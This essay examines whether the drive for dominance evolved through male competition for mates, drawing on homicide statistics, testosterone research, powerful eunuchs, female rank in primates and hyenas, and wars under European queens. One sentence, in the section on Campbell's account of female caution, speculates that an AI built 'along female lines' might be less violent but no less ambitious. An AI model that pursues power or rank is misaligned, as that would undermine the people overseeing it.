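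Men take slightly more risks than women on average. In 1999, Byrnes, Miller and Schafer analysed 150 studies of activities ranging from gambling to driving and found a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen man would take more risks than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time.

These averages are compatible with the homicide figures, because a moderate average difference can produce a very lopsided ratio at the extreme. Suppose aggressiveness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, and men average 0.6 standard deviations higher. If one man in 1,000 exceeds a certain level, only about one woman in 9,000 does. The nine-to-one ratio among homicide suspects therefore does not show that ordinary men and women differ greatly.

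### Strength, policing, upbringing and poverty

Men's greater strength surely explains part of the sex difference in fist fights, because stronger people suffer less in a fight and are more likely to win it. Strength should matter less in a shooting, yet guns accounted for about 75% of recorded killings in the Americas in 2021 and the sex difference did not disappear there. Strength matters hardly at all in driving, but in the United States in 1970 men died at the wheel more often than women per mile driven, and the gap was widest in the late teens and early twenties. Kanazawa and Still, in *Why Men Commit Crimes (and Why They Desist)*, also mention that physically smaller boys are more delinquent, which is a puzzle if strength is the explanation.

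Policing could distort the figures if officers suspect men more readily or catch teenagers more easily than careful adults. This is a serious concern for arrests for theft or brawling, but less so for homicide, because a killing usually leaves a body and prompts an investigation. Bias would also have to be very large to produce nine male suspects for every female one.

Upbringing is a stronger rival explanation for young men's violence. In several societies, a man gains status by accepting a challenge to fight and may ruin his reputation by refusing. A social explanation can also account for the age pattern. Moffitt (1993) notes that official crime rates peak at about age 17 and that almost 85% of former delinquents have stopped offending by 28. She attributed most teenage offending to the years between physical maturity and adult privileges, when teenagers copy delinquent peers who seem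 to have the independence they want. In her account, they stop when they can become independent in other ways as adults.

Moffitt's explanation competes directly with Wilson and Daly's because it treats status as important but not mates. However, it fits the historical evidence less well. Crime rose and fell with age in England and Wales in the 1840s in much the same way as in later periods, even though most teenagers were already at work and the wait for adult roles was presumably different.

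Poverty helps to explain which men kill, but it does not explain why women in poor neighbourhoods rarely do. A link between poverty and homicide does not show which theory is right, because Wilson and Daly also expect more violence from men with poor prospects.

### Campbell's account of female caution

In 1999 the psychologist Anne Campbell asked why women avoid physical danger. She argued that for most of human history an infant's survival depended more on its mother than on its father, so a woman who risked her life also risked her children's. Selection should therefore have made women more afraid of injury and more inclined to compete in safer ways.

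In a hypothetical example, a mother and a father each have two small children and can expect three more. A fight carries a 2% risk of death for either parent, and the prize is worth an average of 0.07 extra children to either. If the mother dies, each small child has a 50% chance of dying too; if the father dies, the chance is 10%. The mother's expected loss from fighting is therefore 0.02 × (3 + 1) = 0.08 children, and the father's is 0.02 × (3 + 0.2) = 0.064. On average, fighting leaves the father with more children and the mother with fewer.

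An essay in Quillette (2018) makes a similar point about war. A young man who dies in battle may leave a pregnant partner whose family will help raise the child, whereas a pregnant woman who fights risks the child's life as well as her own.

If Campbell is right, women may want rank as much as men do and differ mainly in how much they will risk for it. Archer's finding that the sexes are about equally angry fits this, as do their nearly equal levels of indirect aggression. An AI developed "along female lines", as Pinker put it, might then be less violent but no less ambitious.

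The ages of killers cannot distinguish Wilson and Daly's account from Campbell's, because the gap between men and women should be widest in early adulthood under both. In Wilson and Daly's account, men are competing for wives at that age, and in Campbell's, women are protecting infants. Among Australian offenders aged 18 to 24, men outnumbered women by about 23 to 1, though there were only six women. At 35 to 49 the ratio was about 5 to 1. In Hungary it fell from about 8 to 1 at 18 to 24 to about 3 to 1 at 35 to 59.

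### Why homicide rates vary so much

Neither theory can explain the level of homicide with evolved dispositions alone. The highest national homicide rate in South America was more than 16 times the lowest, according to a 2019 release from the UN Information Service. Europe's rate fell by 63% between 2002 and the late 2010s, according to figures UNODC published in 2019, but human genes did not change appreciably in that time.

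The age at which men kill varies much less from place to place than the rate at which they kill. In the late twentieth century, men in Chicago killed unrelated men at a peak rate about 30 times that in England and Wales, yet the killers' median age was 24 in Chicago and 25 in England and Wales. Evolution may have more influence on who is most likely to kill than on how many people kill.

Killings between men also seem to vary more than other kinds. *Homicide and Gender*, from HEUNI, a European crime-prevention institute linked to the UN, notes that male and female victims tend to be similar in number where homicide is rare. Rates of killing by partners and relatives are fairly stable across regions. Societies have therefore probably been most successful at reducing the kind of violence that Wilson and Daly set out to explain.

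Daly and Wilson, in *Homicide and cultural evolution*, accept that homicide rates "vary dramatically between societies". They prefer to explain the differences by how people pursue their interests in local conditions, and object to treating people as passive recipients of their culture. This is reasonable, but a theory in which men respond to circumstances can accommodate almost any homicide rate unless its proponents specify beforehand which circumstances matter and by how much. Pinker has credited their 1988 book *Homicide* with alerting him to the long historical decline in killing, which he later wrote about in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*.

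### How little power violence wins

Wilson and Daly's explanation requires that dangerous competition once increased reproductive success, at least for men with few alternatives. Not all evidence from small-scale societies supports this. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, violent men did not have greater reproductive success than other men, according to the Quillette essay. Evidence from one society cannot settle the question, and a taste for risk could have increased reproductive success through hunting or raiding even if killing did not.

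Today most violence by young men gains them no office, little wealth and hardly any control over other people. A staff report on homicide in 17 American cities described many killings as spontaneous acts of passion. Taking over a company or a government usually requires allies and years of planning, and stabbing someone over an insult probably makes it harder to find allies or carry out long-term plans. White-collar crime, which has more in common with the pursuit of wealth and position, peaks at a much later age than robbery.

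A fight over an insult may reflect a drive for dominance. But where the police offer little protection, a man who lets insults pass may invite robbery, so reacting aggressively can protect his property. Homicide records seldom contain enough about motive to distinguish between these explanations.

Pinker's 2015 essay groups despots with psychopathic killers, but their ages are some reason to treat them separately. People are most likely to kill at around age 20, and very few despots are that young. The ambition to rule may begin just as early and take decades to succeed, but evidence for that would have to come from politicians' lives, not homicide records.

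## Testosterone and the pursuit of rank

Men's testosterone peaks in early adulthood, at about the age when men are most likely to kill, and then declines. The hormone may make men violent and ambitious, and Pinker assumes some link of this kind when he writes of "testosterone-sensitive circuits". But competing may also raise a man's testosterone, because levels of the hormone change with what an animal is doing. The main theory of how competition and testosterone affect each other comes from studies of wild birds.

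### Three levels of testosterone in birds

By 1990 biologists had tracked testosterone in free-living males of more than 20 bird species and found that the patterns varied widely. In *The "Challenge Hypothesis"*, Wingfield, Hegner and colleagues (1990) tried to explain this variation by how each species mates and breeds. They distinguished three levels. Level A is the small amount that the testes release outside the breeding season. Longer days in spring raise testosterone to level B, which is enough for sperm production and normal reproductive behaviour. Level C is the maximum, which males are supposed to reach when they face rivals or meet fertile females.

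The challenge hypothesis holds that males do not keep their testosterone at its maximum, level C, all season because high testosterone interferes with caring for young. *Pair-bonding, fatherhood, and the role of testosterone* (Grebe, Sarafin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1987 experiment on sparrows that supports this. Males injected with testosterone competed more with other males and fed their young far less often, while males given a drug that blocks the hormone did the opposite.

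A father that cares for his young should therefore stay near level B and rise to level C only briefly, whereas a male that leaves the work to females should stay near level C throughout. The caring father should then show the larger response to a rival. In invented units, he might rise fivefold, from 1 to 5, while a male already at 4 could rise by only a quarter.

Early comparisons between species fitted this prediction, but most took level C from the seasonal peak and assumed that contests had caused it. *Distinguishing seasonal androgen responses from male-male androgen responsiveness* (Goymann, Landys and Wingfield, 2007) showed that this assumption was often wrong. Male blue tits have about 0.6 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre of blood while caring for young and 5.4 during egg-laying, but their testosterone falls when researchers confront them with a rival male. Testosterone generally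 rose after a staged intrusion in species that raise several broods a year, but not in species that raise only one. In starlings, an empty nest box raised testosterone as much as one with a rival beside it.

Male black redstarts show no rise in testosterone during territorial disputes, and blocking the hormone does not make them defend their territories less aggressively, according to *Life-history and hormonal control of aggression in black redstarts*. In the Arctic shorebirds compared earlier, males of the polygynous species had higher baseline testosterone, as predicted. But when Krietsch and colleagues injected males of both species with a hormone that stimulates testosterone production, the size of the response did not differ between the species.

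Moore, Hernandez and Goymann (2019) combined experiments on other vertebrates. Testosterone and related hormones often rose in fish that faced a rival, but the results for amphibians, reptiles and mammals were mixed. They suggest that fish differ because a male defending a nest is also attracting females and protecting eggs, so one hormone can promote all three activities without conflict. Goymann, Moore and Oliveira (2019) revised the challenge hypothesis in *Challenge Hypothesis 2.0*, proposing that testosterone responds more to encounters with females than to encounters with rivals. This fits the view that mating drove the evolution of male competition, but it makes a rise in testosterone a poor sign that an animal is contesting its rank.

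### Winning, losing and aggression in people

In 1998 the sociologists Allan Mazur and Alan Booth argued that testosterone in men both responds to contests and influences them. They proposed that it rises before a contest, then stays high in the winner and drops in the loser, which leads winners to seek further contests and losers to withdraw. In 2006 Archer adapted the challenge hypothesis to humans. Because humans have no breeding season, his version concerns contests, courtship and fatherhood.

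Winners' testosterone seems to rise more than losers', though only slightly on average. A 2017 meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues found a clearer difference in sport than in laboratory contests. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* describes an experiment in which men and women competed alone or in teams. The clearest hormonal link with aggression involved the stress hormone cortisol. Among people who competed alone, higher cortisol at the start was associated with less aggression in men and more in women.

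Brief contact with women may also raise men's testosterone, as the revised hypothesis would predict. *Hormonal changes of intimate partner violence perpetrators* reports a small but statistically significant rise across six earlier studies. The average rise was no longer significant when a seventh sample, of men who had been violent to their partners, was added.

The best summary of the evidence on aggression is *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2020). It separately examines people's usual testosterone levels, short-term changes in those levels, and experiments in which researchers administered the hormone.

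| Measure of testosterone | Correlation with aggression | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Usual level, men | 0.071 | 0.041 to 0.101 |
| Usual level, women | 0.002 | −0.041 to 0.044 |
| Short-term change, men | 0.162 | 0.076 to 0.246 |
| Short-term change, women | 0.010 | −0.090 to 0.109 |
| Administered testosterone, overall | 0.046 | −0.015 to 0.108 |

A man's usual testosterone level accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in aggression among men, and short-term changes account for only about 2.6%. The correlation between usual level and aggression was stronger in samples that included criminal offenders (0.17) than in other samples (0.03). The larger figure for short-term changes is in line with the challenge hypothesis, but it does not show that the changes cause aggression, because a provocation could raise both testosterone and aggression. Only the experiments test causation directly,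 and their average effect was not significantly different from zero.

Very high doses of testosterone may increase aggression. In *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* (2021), Chegeni and colleagues combined 12 randomised trials with 562 healthy men and found that men on steroids described themselves as more aggressive. In one well-known trial, 600 milligrams of testosterone a week for six weeks increased manic and aggressive responses. But *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* describes another trial in which 200 milligrams a week reduced anger and did not increase aggression in men whose own production was low.

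Self-reports also depend on what people expect the hormone to do. In a small Finnish trial from 1994, men who took a placebo reported more irritability and anger than men who took testosterone.

### Does testosterone promote whatever earns status?

If testosterone increases the desire for status, its weak link with aggression is less surprising, because violence seldom earns status in an office or a laboratory. Under this refined theory, the hormone should make people aggressive where toughness wins respect and generous or honest where those qualities do.

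Several small experiments seemed to support the idea that testosterone promotes the pursuit of rank. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Eisenegger and colleagues reported that women given testosterone made fairer offers, but the effect appeared only after adjusting for whether each woman believed she had received it. Those who believed they had received it made lower offers. Dreher and colleagues injected 40 men with testosterone or placebo and found that testosterone made men punish unfair partners more and reward generous ones more. In 2012 Wibral and colleagues found that men given testosterone lied less about private dice rolls that determined their pay. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) reported that men given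 testosterone had a greater liking for products that signal rank.

Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009) found the opposite in *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*. They tested 25 men on both testosterone and placebo, and the men were 27% less generous on testosterone. A supporter of the status theory could explain both results by saying that meanness impressed people in one experiment and generosity in another. Neither result tests the theory unless researchers specify beforehand what will earn status.

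The largest test so far gave little support to any of these findings. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,000 Canadian men to receive a nasal gel containing either 11 milligrams of testosterone or none. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which gel each man had received. Earlier work had shown that this dose raises testosterone in the blood by 60% to 80%. Half an hour after receiving the gel, the men began a series of tasks for real money. The team had published its nine main predictions and planned analyses a few months after recruitment began in 2018, before anyone looked at the data.

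None of the nine predictions held. Testosterone changed the average offer in the ultimatum game by about five cents out of ten dollars, well within the range of chance. It did not affect whether men rejected unfair offers, trusted others, repaid trust, gave to a stranger or took financial risks. It also did not make them noticeably more willing to compete. When they could choose between payment for each correct answer and a tournament, the share choosing the tournament was 1.9 percentage points higher on testosterone, with a 95% range from 4.1 points lower to 7.9 points higher. The effect was no stronger among men who had rated themselves as more dominant.

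One task tested the status theory. If costly gifts earn more status and testosterone increases the desire for status, men on testosterone should be less discouraged when helping a charity costs more, but they were not. The trial gives strong evidence against effects larger than about 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Effects of this size are conventionally considered small.

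Dreber and colleagues point out that earlier studies with significant results had between 24 and 118 participants. In samples that small, chance can produce large differences, and researchers who measure many outcomes will usually find one that looks significant. Henderson and colleagues repeated the honesty test in 2018 with 242 men and found no effect on lying.

The trial included no women, and it tested a single short-lived rise in testosterone, not months or years of high levels. The men also made their choices at isolated computers, where they could gain little status. That is a fair objection to using the trial against the status theory, but it applies equally to earlier experiments that used the same kinds of games to support the theory.

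Testosterone may still have some effect when people are provoked. *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males* (Wagels, Votinov and colleagues, 2018) reports a placebo-controlled experiment with 103 men, in which testosterone made them react more strongly to provocation. Other researchers have reported that the hormone makes only some men more aggressive, such as those with particular personality traits. These findings come mostly from samples of about a hundred, so they need the same large-scale testing as the economic game results.

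### The fall at fatherhood

In humans, the evidence supports the prediction about caring males better than the predictions about contests. Studies had long found lower testosterone in fathers than in childless men, but they measured each man only once, so men with low testosterone might have been more likely to become fathers. Gettler, McDade and colleagues (2011), in *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males*, established which came first by measuring 624 men in the Philippines twice, 4.5 years apart.

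Among men who were single and childless at about 21, those with high morning testosterone were more likely to have a partner and a child at the second visit, so low testosterone did not explain why they became fathers. By then, the new fathers' testosterone had fallen by a median of 26% in the morning and 34% in the evening, significantly more than in men who stayed single and childless.

It is less certain that childcare causes the fall. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had lower testosterone than fathers who did none. Gettler and his co-authors explained in Scientific American's *Fatherhood, Childcare, and Testosterone* that testosterone at 21 did not predict how much care a man later gave, so men with naturally low levels were probably not more willing carers. The evening fall was also larger in fathers of newborns, at 49%. But when the team measured 42 fathers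 before and after they spent time with their children, testosterone did not change within an hour. In a later analysis, Gettler, McDade and colleagues (2015) found that evening testosterone fell more than expected even in new fathers who did not live with their children. Sleep, sex and relationships change when a baby arrives, and any of these changes could contribute.

The pattern also appears outside the Philippines. Grebe and colleagues combined 114 results from 66 studies and found lower testosterone in men with partners than in single men, and in fathers than in childless men. Men who were more committed to their partners or children also had lower levels. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (2026) describes the effect of fatherhood as small to medium.

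*Testosterone Levels Are Negatively Associated with Childlessness in Males* found that, in a sample of 754 men, fathers had less testosterone than childless men, but fathers with more children had more than fathers with fewer. The second finding complicates the idea that testosterone simply falls as the demands of care grow, which would predict less testosterone in a father of four than in a father of one.

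A fall in testosterone is also not the same as a fall in ambition. The Filipino study measured hormones and childcare, and many new fathers have a stronger reason than before to want a promotion. The evidence supports a link between testosterone and the balance between seeking mates and raising children. It would support a link with the desire for rank only if that desire fell along with testosterone.

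### What is known about women

Women's testosterone levels did not predict their aggression in the studies that Geniole and colleagues combined. This may be partly because saliva tests are less reliable at the low concentrations found in women, and unreliable measurements hide real correlations. Still, the estimate for women's usual level comes from 2,212 women and is consistent only with a very weak link.

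Some of the changes associated with family life occur in women too. Mothers have less testosterone on average than women without children, according to *Hormonal and behavioral responses to an infant simulator in women*, even though the hormone rises in pregnancy. Women with partners may also have less than single women. The challenge hypothesis concerned males, so it was not meant to explain these changes.

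Experiments have found no consistent effect of testosterone on women's economic choices. One small study reported that it made women less trusting but more willing to repay trust. A longer trial gave 200 postmenopausal women testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks and found no effect on their behaviour in a range of economic tasks, though it could have missed small effects. Nobody has yet shown that testosterone explains any large differences among women in how much they want rank.

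### Eunuchs who ruled

Historical cases test the link between testosterone and the pursuit of rank more severely than laboratory studies do, because some men have sought and held great power after losing their testes, which make nearly all of a man's testosterone. Agha Mohammad Khan, the son of a chief of the Qajar tribe in Persia, was about six when a rival ruler had him castrated, apparently to prevent him from becoming a contender for power. He spent much of his youth as a hostage. After escaping in 1779, he fought for about fifteen years to defeat his rivals, including several of his own brothers. He ordered thousands of men blinded in the captured city of Kerman, sacked Tbilisi and had himself crowned shah in 1796. His servants murdered him the following year, but the dynasty he founded lasted until 1925.

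He was unusual in taking a throne, but many eunuchs rose high at court. In Byzantium, Basil Lekapenos, an emperor's illegitimate son castrated by his family in childhood, dominated the government for much of the later tenth century. Custom barred eunuchs from becoming emperor, which was one reason emperors trusted them with high office. In China, Wei Zhongxian had himself castrated as an adult to enter palace service, and by the 1620s he controlled much of the Ming government and was having his opponents tortured and killed.

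These men show that a person can pursue power ruthlessly for decades without normal adult testosterone or any prospect of fathering children. Agha Mohammad Khan and Basil Lekapenos never went through a normal male puberty either. High testosterone in adulthood is therefore not necessary for ambition.

Powerful eunuchs are weak evidence about how common ambition is without testosterone. The Ming palaces employed many thousands of eunuchs, and historians remember the few who became powerful. Castration might have considerably reduced the average man's ambition and still left some men with plenty. Eunuchs also had unusual reasons to seek power. A eunuch without allies at court was in constant danger, and a boy from a poor family had few other routes to wealth. Some of these men may have wanted power mainly for safety or wealth, not to outrank others.

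Eunuchs also do not refute the claim that competition for mates produced the dominance drive, since a man can keep an inherited motive after losing the ability to reproduce. Agha Mohammad Khan's conquests benefited his relatives, since a nephew succeeded him and had an enormous number of children, but he need not have been trying to help them.

Castration at six also comes too late to undo early development. Boys produce large amounts of testosterone before birth and again in the first months of life, and both surges may affect the brain. Evidence that they shape adult ambition is thin. *Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?* compared hormones in the umbilical cord blood of about 200 Australians with their choices at ages 25 to 27, including how willing they were to compete, and found no link. But 200 people are too few to detect a small effect, and testosterone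 in male fetuses peaks months before birth. If Pinker's "testosterone-sensitive circuits" are circuits that the hormone builds in the womb, a eunuch could have them too.

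## Female competition for rank and resources

The existence of powerful eunuchs does not show how ambition evolved. In many mammals, high-ranking females raise more young than low-ranking ones, usually without extra mates. Selection may therefore have favored ambition in females directly, rather than females only inheriting it from fathers whose rank won them mates.

### What females compete for

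Female mammals can usually find a mate, so their reproduction depends more on getting enough food for pregnancy and milk and on keeping their young alive. *Female competition and its evolutionary consequences in mammals* (Stockley and Bro-Jørgensen, 2011) describes how females compete for many of the things they need. In winter, high-ranking female reindeer feed in better places and gain weight, while low-ranking ones lose it. High-ranking vervet monkeys kept the best drinking sites during a water shortage. High-ranking long-tailed macaques are more likely to feed in the middle of the group, where they are safer from predators. Some female house mice in crowded populations cannot breed because others hold the nest sites. Where group members help to rear the young, females also compete for helpers.

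The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy was among the first to take competition between females seriously. In the 1970s she studied langurs, monkeys of South Asia, and saw females mate with many males even when they were not ovulating. This did not fit Trivers's theory, and at first she did not trust her observations, according to Inference's *hogamous higamous*. She suggested that females did this because a male is less likely to kill an infant that might be his. In her 1981 book *The Woman That Never Evolved*, she argued that rivalry among females had also shaped primate societies, and that the naturally uncompetitive woman was a myth.

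Biologists disagree about whether to call this sexual selection. In some dung beetles, both sexes have horns and use them to fight over dung, in which the females lay their eggs. Winning gets males more matings and lets females lay more eggs. If sexual selection means selection through success in mating, it explains the males' horns but not the females'. Some biologists attribute the females' horns to social selection, by which they mean the effects of all social competition, not Roughgarden's theory. The zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Elise Huchard object in *Social competition and selection in males and females* that this attributes similar horns, used in the same kind of fight, to different evolutionary processes.

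The point about the beetles is fair, but the narrow definition is more useful for testing the mating explanation of the dominance drive, because it separates the mating benefits of rank from the benefits in food and safety.

Females sometimes fight over males. After poachers killed most of the male saiga antelopes in one population, females began to compete aggressively for the remaining males. A food shortage cannot explain this aggression, because the population had shrunk and each animal had more to eat.

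### Inherited rank in baboons and macaques

Female baboons spend their lives in the group they were born in. A daughter usually ranks just below her mother and above her older sisters, as *Glucocorticoid exposure predicts survival in female baboons* explains. Many macaques follow similar rules. Mothers and other relatives back a young female in her quarrels, so her position depends more on her family than on her strength.

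In Amboseli, Kenya, where biologists have watched baboons since 1971, 23% of infants die in their first year, and only about half of females live to the typical age of first birth, about six. *Social influences on survival and reproduction* (Alberts, 2018) reports that high-ranking females there reproduce faster. Rivalry between females probably causes a few infant deaths, but the exact number is unknown because observers had good evidence about the cause of only 67 of 287 infant deaths.

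Other studies give more direct evidence of the harm. Groups of female yellow baboons attack females that are about to ovulate, and the victims then take more cycles to conceive. The attackers are often pregnant, so they are not competing for sperm. In captive bonnet macaques, low-ranking mothers lost more infants because higher-ranking females attacked them. In some monkey species, females are also more aggressive towards the daughters of low-ranking mothers than towards the sons. Daughters stay in the group and become rivals, while sons leave.

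Stockley and Bro-Jørgensen list many species in which high-ranking females do better. The table gives some of their examples and adds mountain gorillas, from *Dominance rank but not body size influences female reproductive success*.

| Species | Advantages of high-ranking females |
|---|---|
| Red deer | Calve five days earlier on average; calves are heavier and survive better |
| Yellow baboon | Mature earlier; shorter intervals between births |
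| Long-tailed macaque | Infants survive better; sons more often reach top rank in another group |
| Chimpanzee | Shorter intervals between births; infants survive better; daughters mature faster |
| Spotted hyena | Cubs grow faster and survive better; daughters breed younger |
| Mountain gorilla | Shorter intervals between births (average 44.5 months) |

Small advantages of this kind add up, even if a high-ranking female has no more mates than her rivals. Suppose a low-ranking female breeds for 12 years, gives birth every 24 months and loses half her infants, so that she raises three. A high-ranking female who gives birth every 21 months over the same period and keeps 55% of her infants raises almost 3.8, or 26% more. If her daughters inherit her rank and do equally well, she will have about 58% more grandchildren through them.

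These are correlations, and healthy females might both rise in rank and raise more young. That is less likely where rank is inherited, though a mother may pass on good genes along with her position. The gorillas' rank was unrelated to their body size, which also counts against this explanation, but the link between rank and birth intervals was only just statistically significant. Spotted hyenas provide better evidence. When prey is plentiful, low-ranking females have more young than usual but high-ranking females do not, as expected if rank matters because it secures food.

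High rank does not always benefit females. An eight-year study of Japanese macaques fed by people found no effect of rank on females' reproduction. Among yellow baboons, most of the benefits of rank disappeared while the population was collapsing and nearly every female was doing badly.

Biologists often assume that males gain more from rank than females do. This may be true in most species, but Clutton-Brock and Huchard found no study of a social vertebrate that had compared the effects of rank on lifetime reproduction in both sexes. Females often keep high rank into old age, whereas males may hold it only briefly.

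### Hyenas and meerkats

Spotted hyenas live in clans of several families of related females, their young, and immigrant males. A cub ranks just below its mother, and every female outranks every immigrant male, according to *Maladaptive evolution or how a beneficial mutation may get lost*. High-ranking females get priority at carcasses, so they breed faster and live longer, which makes reproduction very unequal among females.

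Hormones are a popular explanation for female hyenas' dominance, partly because their genitals look like a male's. In late pregnancy, dominant females have more androgens (hormones such as testosterone) than low-ranking females, and the cubs of mothers with high levels are more aggressive. But by 2011 biologists had reported only one species, the rock hyrax, in which females dominated males and had more testosterone than the males did. Even in this small African mammal, a female's testosterone did not predict her rank.

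Social support explains more of female hyenas' dominance over males than androgens before birth do. A female lives among relatives who help her in disputes, while an immigrant male arrives without them. A young male who has not yet left home ranks just below his mother and above females from lower-ranking families. He loses that position when he moves to another clan, although neither his biology nor his upbringing has changed. Androgens before birth may still make cubs more aggressive, but they cannot account for that fall in rank.

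Competition among female meerkats is harsher. In each group, one dominant female produces most of the pups and the others help to rear them. When she is pregnant, she attacks some of the other females until they leave the group for a time. She mostly targets older, pregnant or distantly related females, which are the most likely to compete with her. The stress of eviction makes these females less likely to conceive and more likely to miscarry. Female meerkats also kill each other's pups. When a dominant female dies, others fight repeatedly for her place, and the winner puts on weight, which allows her to have larger litters. Hormones may be more important here than in hyenas. Drea, Davies and colleagues (2021) link the competition to androgens, with effects that carry over from mothers to their young, in *An intergenerational androgenic mechanism of female intrasexual competition*.

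Trivers's theory can explain competition among female jacanas but not among female meerkats, which compete more intensely than males even though they bear and suckle the young. Clutton-Brock, Hodge and colleagues suggest in *Intrasexual competition and sexual selection in cooperative mammals* that this is because what a female needs to breed is concentrated in a single position in each group. A female meerkat who takes over a group gains a territory and helpers.

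In most species, open fights are rarer, shorter and less damaging among females than among males. A male who wins a fight may gain several matings within days, but a female cannot speed up her pregnancies to match. A mother's injuries also endanger her young, as Campbell argued for women. A female who lives with her rivals can often dominate them while they are still too young and weak to fight back. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* notes that animals sometimes settle conflicts over breeding in ways that appear peaceful. A group with few fights may still have a strict hierarchy, because a subordinate who expects to lose has no reason to fight.

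### Contests between males and females

Biologists long assumed that male primates dominate females. In *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (2025), Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues tested this assumption using 253 studies of 121 species. They counted contests between adult males and adult females, including physical fights, threats and signals of submission. An animal won if it showed no submission and its opponent showed only submission. They called one sex strictly dominant if it won more than 90% of these contests, or if the original study reported that it always won.

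Counts of wins in contests between males and females were available for 151 populations of 84 species. Females were strictly dominant, winning at least 90% of contests, in 20 populations (13%), and males were strictly dominant in 25 (17%). In the other 106, neither sex reached 90%, or males and females seldom had contests. The share of contests that females won also varied between populations of the same species, from 48% to 79% in bonobos and from 0% to 61% in patas monkeys.

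Females had the most power over males where males could not easily monopolise them. They were strictly dominant in 53% of monogamous species but in no polygynous ones. They also had more power in species that live in trees, where a female can escape more easily, and in species whose males are no larger than females. Males usually won contests in species where they were more than 50% heavier than females. Females also tended to have more power where they competed intensely with each other. They won an average of 92% of contests against males in pair-living species and 82% in solitary ones, where they seldom tolerate other breeding females nearby.

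In group-living species, however, females won only 18% of contests. A threshold of 90% also makes strict male dominance look rare, since a population in which males win 85% of contests counts as having no strict bias. Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari (2023), in *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power*, classified primate societies differently and found that male-biased power was the most common pattern. The two papers are compatible because males usually have the advantage in group-living primates, but in most populations they do not have complete control.

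Huchard and colleagues tested each factor separately, but many of them occur together, so they cannot say which matter most. Strict female dominance is concentrated in lemurs and their relatives, but the main results held without lemurs. Strict male dominance is found mainly among great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, which are more closely related to us than lemurs are. Huchard and colleagues nevertheless think that power was moderately biased or evenly balanced in our ancestors, because men are only moderately larger than women and human societies are flexible. Their guess is reasonable, but comparisons among living primates cannot confirm it.

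The results partly support the mating explanation of male dominance. Where males compete for several females, they evolve large bodies and teeth, which they can also use against females. But the outcome of a contest between a male and a female is weak evidence of which sex is more motivated to win. A female baboon gives way to a male twice her weight, yet she may spend years defending her rank against other females.

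### Rivalry among women

Rank seems to help women raise children too. In 2020 Alami and colleagues found that among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, the children of women with more political influence were taller and heavier for their age and had fewer common illnesses, even after adjusting for household income and the parents' size. The study covered one community, and causation could run the other way, since healthy children may leave a mother more time for politics. Still, a benefit like this could have made rank worth having for women even without extra mates.

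Co-wives compete most directly because they share a husband's land, food and attention. In the 1990s the anthropologist Beverly Strassmann found that Dogon children in Mali were more likely to die young in polygynous households than in monogamous ones. Villagers suspected co-wives of poisoning each other's children, but nobody has shown that this explains the deaths. Co-wives also cooperate in many societies, particularly in farm work and childcare.

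Women in monogamous marriages still compete with one another. *Married women with children experience greater intrasexual competition than their male counterparts* found more same-sex rivalry among married mothers than among married fathers. Women can harm a rival indirectly by spreading rumours or turning her friends against her. A woman who loses allies this way may also lose help with her children. Boys use such indirect aggression almost as much as girls, so it is not a specifically female substitute for fighting.

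Fewer women than men seek political office. In 2011, the political scientists Jennifer Lawless and Richard Fox surveyed Americans in law, business, education and political activism, the fields that most candidates come from. They found that 62% of men and 46% of women had considered running. The figure for women is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lack political ambition. Considering a run also doesn't necessarily reflect a desire to dominate, since some candidates mainly want to improve schools.

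Women who become national leaders are a poor sample of women in general. Indira Gandhi led India to victory over Pakistan in 1971 and later suspended civil liberties to stay in power, and Margaret Thatcher went to war for the Falkland Islands. Pacific Standard's *Queens on Attack* (2015) asks whether they were unusually aggressive women who had fought their way to power, or whether many other women would have done the same. Studying elected leaders cannot answer this, because elections select for ambition in both sexes, so hereditary monarchy provides a better test.

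### Queens and war

*Queens* (Dube and Harish, 2020) compared wars under European kings and queens from the late fifteenth century to the early twentieth. It covered 193 reigns in 18 states that had had at least one queen. A simple comparison could mislead, because a country at war might have avoided putting a woman on the throne. Dube and Harish therefore looked for accidents of birth that affected the chance of a queen. A queen was less likely to follow a monarch whose first child was a boy, and more likely to follow one who had a sister.

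Invented figures can show how the method works. Suppose queens follow 10% of monarchs whose first child was a boy and 30% of those whose first child was a girl, and the next reign is at war in 30% of years after a boy and 36% after a girl. Parents could not choose the sex of their first child. If the child's sex affects war only by making a queen more likely, then a 20-point increase in queens produced a 6-point increase in war, so a queen raises the chance of war by 6/20, or 30 percentage points.

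Dube and Harish found that queens were at war more than kings. Unmarried queens were attacked more often than unmarried kings, perhaps because neighbours thought them weak. Married queens attacked other states more often than married kings did, and were also more likely to fight alongside allies. They suggest that a queen with a capable husband could pursue a more aggressive policy because queens often put their husbands in charge of the army or economic reform, while kings seldom gave their wives such roles.

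The method fails if the lack of a son leads to war other than by putting a queen on the throne. When Maria Theresa inherited the Habsburg lands in 1740, rivals disputed the succession and Frederick II of Prussia invaded Silesia within two months. The lack of a male heir contributed a good deal to that war, which is better evidence of Frederick's ambition than of hers. In the invented example, if disputed successions alone accounted for 2 points of the increase in war after a first-born girl, the estimated effect of a queen would fall from 30 points to 20.

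The comparison based on sisters has a different problem. Royal sisters often married into foreign dynasties, and *A Network of Thrones* found that wars became more frequent and longer after the death of a relative who had linked two rulers. A sister could therefore affect the chance of war without becoming queen. The comparison by marriage is even weaker, because monarchs and their advisers had some say in whether and whom the monarch married. If a queen's husband ran the army, he may also have been responsible for some of the aggression.

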